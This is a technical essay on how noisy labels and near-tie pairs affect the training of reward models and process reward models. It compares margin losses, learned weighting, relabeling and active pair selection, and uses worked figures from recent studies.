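$$L = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\Delta - \mu) & \text{if } \Delta < \mu \\ -\log\sigma(\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta \geq \mu. \end{cases}$$

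When the average is 1, the push on a pair with a gap of −1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88, while the push on a pair with a gap of 2 stays at 0.12.

This method gave higher accuracy than the plain loss for all five reward models on all six datasets of whole responses, mostly by less than one point. The largest gain was for the smallest model, which went from 58.9% to 65.2% on HH. The 7-billion-parameter model gained between 0.15 and 0.72 points.

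The method seems to help, but it doesn't identify unreliable labels. It strengthens the training signal from pairs with a low or negative model gap, which include many of the pairs with flipped labels.

Act-Adaptive Margin does roughly the opposite. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed it for judging chatbots that play fictional characters. Their reward model can still generate text, so it also gives a probability $\pi(y)$ to each reply. The required gap is

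$$M = \log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-),$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta - M)$ plus a small term that preserves the model's ability to write in character. If the model finds the preferred reply more probable, $M$ is positive and the push is stronger. At a model gap of 0.5, the push is 0.62 for $M = 1$ and only 0.18 for $M = -1$.

Fang and colleagues trained one reward model on 4,873 expert judgments of whether replies fit the character's background, and another on 4,600 judgments of how engaging the replies were. The table shows agreement with human choices, averaged over characters from the training data and new ones.

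| Training | Fits the character | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Act-Adaptive Margin, no text-generation term | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Act-Adaptive Margin with that term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| The same, plus extra data selected by the model | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The gains are large, though the plain models were barely better than chance. On 80,000 general preference pairs, the margin raised the RewardBench score from 87.4 to 90.5 and the JudgeBench score from 66.8 to 68.1, but accuracy on JudgeBench's mathematics questions fell from 85.7% to 75.0%. Margins assigned by GPT-4o gave scores of 88.2 on RewardBench and 66.2 on JudgeBench.

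As written, the formula sums log-probabilities over every token, so a long rejected reply can produce a large required gap whatever its quality. Training can also reduce the loss by making the preferred reply less probable, which shrinks $M$, unless the developer blocks the gradient through $M$. The text-generation term counteracts this, which may be why removing it lowered accuracy.

The extra data in the last row came from unlabeled pairs that the reward model scored with high confidence and from doubtful pairs whose rejected replies the researchers had made worse. In a separate test that started with 4,800 pairs, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds of this, then fell back to 61.3% after four. Fang and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to noisy data.

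### What a small model gap can mean

A small or negative model gap has at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example | What new labels would show | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | An annotator misreads A and C and picks C | Most name the other candidate | Correct or drop the label |
| Near-tie | A and B, with values of 0.60 and 0.50 | The verdicts are split | Keep the gap small |
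| Hard pair | One step factors 481 correctly and the other treats it as prime | Most confirm the original label | Keep training on it |

The gap alone can't distinguish these cases. A PRM that hasn't learned to check for factors may score the false claim about 481 higher, and reducing the pair's weight would then weaken the example most useful for correcting it. PRISM's curriculum, which drops pairs that the PRM ranks against their labels, has the same problem.

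Weighting by the model's own gap can also strengthen an early mistake. Take many pairs like A and B, with 69% of the labels favoring A and 31% favoring B. Suppose early in training the PRM scores B higher by 2, perhaps because B is longer. The model gap is then −2 for labels favoring A and 2 for labels favoring B. The table shows the average push under three weighting rules, treating the weight as fixed during each update.

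| Weight on the loss | Weight of a label for A | Weight of a label for B | Push towards A | Push towards B | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.57 towards A |
| $\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 towards A |
| $\sigma(2\Delta)$ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 towards B |

Without weights, the correct majority of labels quickly reverses the mistake. Weighting by $\sigma(\Delta)$ makes the correction about fourteen times weaker. The steeper weight $\sigma(2\Delta)$ makes the mistake worse, even though more than two-thirds of the labels are right.

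For a weight of $\sigma(a\Delta)$ with $a$ above 1, the two pushes balance when B leads by

$$\frac{1}{a-1}\log\frac{0.69}{0.31}.$$

With $a = 2$, that is a lead of 0.8. The PRM recovers from a smaller lead, but a larger one keeps growing unless other training examples correct it. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it scales both pushes equally.

### Learning the weights

A developer can learn weights that improve another objective, such as the loss on a trusted target set, instead of choosing a weighting rule in advance. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. After the model trains on the weighted pairs, the developer calculates how a small increase in each pair's weight would have changed the target loss, and raises the weight of each pair for which the increase would have lowered it.

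For one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the effect of pair $i$'s weight $w_i$ is approximately

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the pair's own loss. A pair gains weight if learning from it also improves the target loss. A hard pair can therefore gain weight despite its negative model gap, provided that the target set contains similar problems.

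Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, replace the trusted labels with a consistency test. Their weight is $\sigma(a\Delta + b)$, where a small network sets $a$ and $b$ from the difference and the sum of the two responses' scores. To train this network, they reword a prompt by translating it into Chinese and back. If the model is at least 60% confident about which response is better for the original prompt, its prediction becomes the target for the reworded prompt.

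The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, after randomly reversing 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. GPT-5.1 compared each method's outputs with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. If its verdict changed when the outputs were presented in a different order, the comparison counted as a tie. The two baselines shown are rDPO, which corrects the loss using the known noise rate, and Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for unreliable data.

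| Wins against ordinary DPO, by share of labels reversed | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 30% | TL;DR 40% | HH 20% | HH 30% | HH 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 45.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight $\sigma(\Delta)$ | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| Weights learned from a trusted set | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |
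| Weights learned from consistency | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

The consistency method did best or close to best throughout. Its 40.6% win rate in the last column is a clear advantage, because ordinary DPO won only 16.6% of those comparisons and the rest were ties. The fixed weight did well in several settings. In DPO every model gap starts at zero, so the weight has no early mistake to preserve. However, the fixed weight fell behind on TL;DR at the highest noise rate.

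The learned weights became less selective as the noise increased. The last column of this table, calculated from the published averages, gives the share of total weight that still went to reversed labels.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | Average weight, unreversed | Average weight, reversed | Share of weight on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.715 | 0.331 | 10% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.687 | 0.391 | 20% |
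| TL;DR | 40% | 0.565 | 0.413 | 33% |
| HH | 20% | 0.535 | 0.386 | 15% |
| HH | 30% | 0.542 | 0.402 | 24% |
| HH | 40% | 0.519 | 0.498 | 39% |

On HH with 40% noise, the weights made little difference. Real data could be harder, because Qu and colleagues reversed labels at random, regardless of how close the candidates were. Labels from people and rollouts are wrong more often on near-ties, where the model gap is small whichever label is right. The consistency test also can't detect a preference that is wrong for both versions of the prompt.

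Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used trusted labels and calculated the effect of each weight over a longer segment of training, typically 5% to 10% of a run. They found that looking only a step or so ahead worked much worse. Their training data were 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. One target set, called STEM, had 6,796 pairs of answers about science, mathematics and programming, and they kept another 6,796 for testing.

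A reward model with half a billion parameters reached a test loss of 0.578 with learned weights. The best competing method, TRAK, which estimates how much each pair helps and drops the least useful, reached 0.619. Without weights, the loss was about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 of a model that always predicts 50%.

These weights measure how useful a pair is for the target, which can differ from how reliable its label is. A correct judgment about a poem may get a low weight because the target set is about science. Two other experiments tested the effect of noisy labels more directly. When the researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, weighting restored most of the lost performance in almost every mixture. They also combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, which agrees with the human votes 68% of the time. Without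 weights, the mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but with weights it gave the best result.

### Learned weights for steps

All the experiments so far in this section used whole responses. *DreamPRM-1.5* (Cao and Xie, 2025) learned weights for a PRM's training data, but the data had score labels instead of comparisons. Each training solution has one weight, which multiplies the summed cross-entropy loss of its steps. The method adjusts the weights so that the PRM's average step score better predicts whether solutions in a separate target set are correct.

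The PRM chose among eight GPT-5-mini answers to each question from MMMU, a college-level test with images. A single answer was correct 80.0% of the time. Choosing with an unweighted PRM lowered accuracy to 79.1%, while learned weights raised it to 84.6%. *DreamPRM* (2025), an earlier method that learns one weight for each dataset instead of each solution, reached 81.2%.

The target set came from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the same test, and this similarity may have helped. On R-Bench-V, which is less similar, choosing among four answers still raised accuracy from 27.9% to as much as 31.3%.

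Training with a weight for each solution often diverged or oscillated at first. Cao and Xie stabilized it with an initial round of ordinary training, limits on the weights, and settings that kept the two kinds of update at compatible speeds. A single weight per solution also can't isolate one bad label, because it applies to every step in the solution.

For pairs of steps, the evidence is limited to simple filters like those in SPPD and PRISM. Neither method learns weights or estimates how often labels are wrong at a given gap.

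### What better estimates cost

Using a separate model avoids some of the circularity of relying on a model's own gap. A developer can split the data in half, train a model on each half, and score each half with the model trained on the other, so no model scores a pair whose label it may have memorized. This takes two extra training runs, compared with ten for the vote described earlier, but errors common to both halves remain.

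A trusted set requires annotation and computing time. For the half-billion-parameter model that Driss and colleagues used, weighting offered a better trade-off than less demanding methods only after about 49 GPU-hours with 40,000 pairs, or 58 with 77,000. They could reuse the result, though, since a simple rule that predicts weights from the text of a pair also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. The trusted set can also be small. With a fixed supply of STEM pairs, using 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss at every budget they tried. Too much optimization is a risk. In one test with 3,000 target pairs, later rounds lowered the target loss but raised the test loss.

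Trusted labels can also guide automated judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated by combining human supervision with language-model judges.

Annotators can supply some of the missing margin information without giving numbers. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), they say which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. The reward model's score gap on the weaker pair then becomes the required gap for the stronger one. This method needs additional judgments, and the required gap still depends on the reward model's scores.

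Repeated labels on a sample are often the cheapest check. Suppose a developer sorts the pairs into five bands by model gap and labels 100 pairs from each band again. If each label in a band is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other, two labels for the same pair disagree with probability

$$r = 2e(1-e).$$

A disagreement rate of 43% implies that about 31% of the labels are wrong, as for A and B, while a rate of 10% implies that only about 5% are. If the band with negative model gaps has a rate as low as 10%, most of its pairs are probably hard ones that should keep their full weight. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the disagreement rate is at most five points.

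Relabeling 500 pairs of steps with eight rollouts per candidate takes 8,000 completions. The new rollouts should preferably come from a different model, because it is less likely to repeat the original model's systematic errors.

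## Whether near-ties should count for less

The argument for giving close pairs less weight is that they have more flipped labels than clear pairs, and flipped labels harm the reward model. The first claim is the safest part of the argument, at least for sampling noise. Among untied labels, 31% are wrong for A and B, compared with 0.4% for A and C.

The claim about harm is weaker. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. More than two-thirds of the labels for A and B are right, so reducing the pair's weight also discounts correct information. The argument holds only if the wrong labels do more harm than the right ones do good.

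### When disagreement is the signal

Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and A beats B 60% of the time. The plain loss is then lowest when the model scores A above B by log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. The 40% of labels that favor B keep the gap this small. If a developer mistook them for errors and flipped them all, the loss would push the two scores apart without limit, even though the steps are nearly equal.

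Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, put this in general form. Let $\omega$ be the rate at which the data prefer the first candidate in a pair. The expected plain loss is then, up to constants that training can't change,

$$\text{average over compared pairs of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\omega \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta)\bigr),$$

where the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the predicted rate equals the actual one and positive otherwise. The best prediction for a near-tie is therefore a rate near 50%, and a mixture of verdicts is how the PRM learns it.

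Close pairs also reveal the most about the size of the gap. Let $y$ be 1 if the first candidate wins and 0 if it loses, and let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. The derivative of the log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \Delta}\Bigl[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\Bigr] = y - p,$$

and its variance, $p(1-p)$, is the Fisher information that one comparison carries about the gap. That is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.045 at a gap of 3. A hundred comparisons measure the gap with a standard error of about 0.20 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare the lopsided case to a chess champion playing a newcomer, where the result says little about how good either player is.

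If the model is right, the unweighted loss already uses this information efficiently. Suppose pair $i$ supplies information $J_i$ about some parameter and the developer gives it a fixed weight $w_i$. With plenty of data, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2 J_i}{\bigl(\sum_i w_i J_i\bigr)^2},$$

which is smallest when all the weights are equal. With two equally informative pairs weighted 1 and 3, it is 10/16 instead of 1/2, so the developer would need 25% more data for the same precision. Shah and colleagues proved a related result for separately scored items. Unweighted maximum likelihood, which is what the plain loss computes, has a worst-case error within a constant factor of the best that any method can achieve.

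### Similar steps and balanced steps

This calculation treats each gap as a separate unknown, but a PRM learns features that it shares across many steps. For a model that scores a candidate with a weighted sum of features $\phi$, Shen and colleagues give the information from one comparison as

$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_1 - \phi_2)(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^\top.$$

The feature difference now matters as much as the uncertainty. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the score gap equals the feature difference.

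| Score gap | Chance that the better one wins | Information about the gap | Information about the feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Near-ties are the least useful pairs for learning the weight, although they are the best for measuring the gap. The most useful pairs for learning the weight are fairly clear ones, with a gap of about 2.4.

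With several features, a near-tie can arise in two ways. The two steps can be almost the same, like two phrasings of one line of algebra, and then a PRM learns almost nothing from comparing them. Or they can differ a lot in ways that cancel out, such as a clever substitution against a long but routine calculation, and then the comparison is very informative about how the two qualities trade off. The label margin is small in both cases, so a developer can't use it to decide which close pairs to keep.

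### Labels that don't average out

The case for equal weights depends on the PRM being trained on many labels for the same or similar pairs. Many datasets have only one label per pair, and a large network can memorize a wrong label instead of averaging it with others. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports this problem in reward models trained on human ratings of hypotheses. When the training data included pairs whose order already followed from other pairs, training accuracy approached 90% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. Leaving out tied pairs raised accuracy.

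Ties aren't harmful everywhere. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict how puzzles and mazes change by comparing their predictions. Whether exact ties were dropped or labeled 0.5 made little difference, and the better choice varied by environment.

Real errors may also not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but that isn't always a reason to give close pairs less weight. Suppose an annotator presses the wrong button 5% of the time, whatever the pair. For a true gap of 3, the better candidate's share of the labels drops from 95.3% to 90.7%, and the learned gap shrinks to 2.28. For the close pair, A and B, the share drops from 60% to 59% and the gap from 0.41 to 0.36. These errors distort the clear pair's gap far more, so giving close pairs less weight would increase the influence of the more distorted gaps.

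The usual argument for giving near-ties less weight does hold when the judge is biased, because its errors all lean the same way. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model a judge's log-odds as the human score gap plus a bias term. A bias of 0.5 toward longer answers, for example, raises the chance that the judge picks the longer answer from 50% to 62% when people are evenly split, but only from 95% to 97% when people already prefer it by a gap of 3. A reward model trained on close pairs from such a judge therefore mostly learns the bias.

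### Weights that change the winner

Weights based on stated strength raise a separate problem. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, with a weight of 1, and 40% clearly prefer B, with a weight of 2. The average loss is

$$L = -0.6 \times 1 \times \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; 0.4 \times 2 \times \log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. It is smallest at $\Delta = \log(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$, so the reward model ranks B first. Without weights, the gap would be 0.41 and A would come first. More labels don't change this, because the weighted loss answers a different question from the one a vote answers.

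How strongly people prefer an answer sometimes matters more than how many prefer it. If most users find A a little more pleasant to read and the rest find that it leaves out something they need, a developer might well want B. But when annotators are judging which reasoning step is correct, a 40% minority isn't right just because its members feel strongly.

Weighting by the label margin is safer for rollouts than this example suggests. Over many batches, the average weight on labels for A minus the average weight on labels for B equals the average difference between their estimated values. That average is the true difference, 0.10 in A's favor, however few rollouts each batch contains. Multiplying by the margin therefore can't reverse the order on average, though it changes the size of the learned gap.

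A developer can avoid the problem by making the weight depend only on the pair, not on which side won. If both terms of the loss above have the same weight, the weight cancels and the minimum stays at 0.41. Suitable weights include the average strength that all annotators gave the pair, whichever side they took, and the absolute size of another model's score gap. In Pukdee and colleagues' formula, such a weight has the same effect as including the pair more often.

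Even these weights can matter if no set of scores fits all the preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that in that case the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores depend on which pairs the data contain. For example, suppose people prefer step X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by 60% to 40%. With equal weights, all three steps get the same score. Doubling the weight of the pair X and Y gives X a score of about 0.08, Z 0 and Y −0.08, so X ranks above Z, although 60% of people prefer Z to X.

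### What a wrong order costs

A search guided by a PRM usually chooses among continuations that one model generated from the same prefix, and many of these will be close in value. A PRM trained mainly on pairs with wide margins may therefore be weakest on the comparisons that come up most often in search.

Wide gaps are of limited use if they reflect differences that don't matter for the task, and Pukdee and colleagues have some evidence of this from whole responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with rated answers. The model trained on Anthropic's HH data learned wider gaps than the one trained on SHP, a set of preferences from Reddit (10.8 against 8.8 on average), but was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). By the researchers' measure, SHP covered the differences that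 matter in the test almost five times better than HH did.

On the other hand, misordering a near-tie does little harm. Choosing B instead of A lowers the chance of success by 0.10, while choosing C lowers it by 0.50. A PRM that picks randomly between A and B lowers it by 0.05 on average, the same as one that picks C over A one time in ten. This is a good reason to give close pairs less weight, even if their labels are correct.

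However, small losses can add up over a long task. Suppose any step can ruin the task for good, and at each step an agent chooses between an action that keeps it on track 98% of the time and one that does so 96% of the time.

| How the agent chooses | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 82% | 36% |
| A coin toss | 74% | 22% |
| Always the worse action | 66% | 13% |

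Over 50 steps, tossing a coin reduces the agent's successes by about two-fifths, although no single choice matters much. The last row describes a PRM with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer steps, which could make it pick the worse step in every close call. The agent would lose fewer successes if it could recover from mistakes, or if only a few of its choices were close.

### Experiments on close and clear pairs

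Direct tests of this question have used whole responses, and most of them trained a language model with DPO rather than a reward model. In several, clear pairs worked better. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three sets of 5,000 pairs each, with score gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1, and wider gaps consistently gave better models. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found the same pattern when they divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating difference and trained on 5,000 pairs from each.

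Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured each pair's difficulty by training models on half the data and calculating their loss on the other half. Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, in order of difficulty, raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, and the researchers conclude that label noise isn't the main reason hard pairs hurt training.

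Reversing those labels would have helped if most of them were backwards. But the reversal test doesn't rule out that the pairs were near-ties with labels close to a coin toss, because reversing such labels would replace one set of errors with another of about the same size.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that difficult pairs are too hard for the model to learn from. In line with this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. A cutoff chosen on a small model could therefore discard pairs that a larger model would learn from.

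Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They used an existing DPO-trained model to calculate a score gap for each pair, then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All the data |
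|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than random selection on all four datasets, but "smallest" here means lowest, with negative gaps first. If a tenth or more of the gaps are negative, every selected pair is one where the selecting model scores the rejected response higher, and few are true near-ties. Gao and colleagues' loss also rises as the signed gap falls, so both teams ranked pairs by much the same quantity, though they used different models to do the ranking and kept different amounts of data. Qi and colleagues' version of the Gao method also did better than a random tenth on every dataset, but by less, so it is hard to say that either end of the scale is the right one.

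Part of the trouble with close pairs is specific to DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses, including the preferred one, when they are similar. Pang and colleagues avoided this by using DPO only on clearer pairs and then training the model to imitate the preferred response in the 7,387 closest pairs. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, though its score on the harder Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Imitation works well for near-ties because a flipped label does little harm when the other response is almost as good. A PRM doesn't assign probabilities to responses, so it can't fail in quite this way. The closest equivalent for a PRM would be to train on the two steps' score labels instead of their comparison, which none of these experiments tested.

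The best evidence on reward models comes from best-of-N data, where a developer samples N responses and pairs the best, as the preferred one, with either the worst or a random one of the others. A larger N widens the gap between the two paired responses, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that it also leaves few comparisons between middling responses. In a synthetic test, a large N worked better with few labels, but with 131,072 labels, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

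With real responses to UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The smaller set needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses. An existing reward model labeled both the training and test pairs, so no training label was wrong by the test's standard. Wide gaps can therefore help even when no labels are flipped. The reversal seen with synthetic data didn't appear here, perhaps because the test pairs rarely required fine distinctions among middling responses.

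The same paper suggests choosing training data to match the comparisons the reward model will have to make in use. For safety, where the model had to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring responses to the pool raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it. On GSM8K, adding top-scoring solutions hurt performance because the test compared correct solutions with plausible wrong ones.

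### Choosing pairs before labeling them

Developers also have to decide how much near-ties matter earlier, when they choose which pairs to label, a step called active selection. The simplest rule is to pick the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. Shen and colleagues compared it with seven others on the HH data, using responses from three language models and an existing reward model as the annotator. The best rules were two versions of D-optimal design, which chooses a set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix. This favors pairs with uncertain outcomes that also differ from one another in many directions, so it avoids labeling near-duplicates.

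Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with 17 language-model judges and human votes from Chatbot Arena. Regret measures how much the resulting choices differ from those of a reference model fitted to human preferences.

| How the pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Closest to 50–50 | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
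| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal style, adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing the closest pairs to label was worse than collecting no new labels. Judge bias probably contributed, since it has the most influence on close calls, and a bias that cancels out over ordinary pairs may not cancel out over a selected set. The large differences in regret correspond to only about one point of agreement with human choices, so the practical effect was modest.

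### Dropping a close pair or labeling it again

A developer who already has a close pair can drop it, keep it with a softened target, or collect more labels. Collecting more labels takes many rollouts for a small gain. Cutting the flip rate for A and B from 34% to 5% takes about 250 extra rollouts and reduces the average loss in success probability from 0.034 to 0.005. That is a gain of about 0.03 each time a search faces a similar choice, provided the PRM learns the correct order from this one pair.

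The same 250 rollouts would label about 15 new pairs at eight per step. If the PRM generalizes well, labeling new pairs is usually a better use of the rollouts, because the new labels add up in the same way as repeated ones and also cover more kinds of step. Dropping the pair saves only training time, since the developer has already run its rollouts. A softened target keeps the evidence from those rollouts without treating A as the certain winner.

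Repeated labels make more sense when a type of close choice recurs throughout a long task, or when the developer suspects that a pair with a small gap is hard but has a clear answer. They are also valuable in test data, because a PRM that always ranks A above B would match only 69% of the untied eight-rollout labels for that pair. A developer who tests on such labels could mistake a perfect ranking for a mediocre one.
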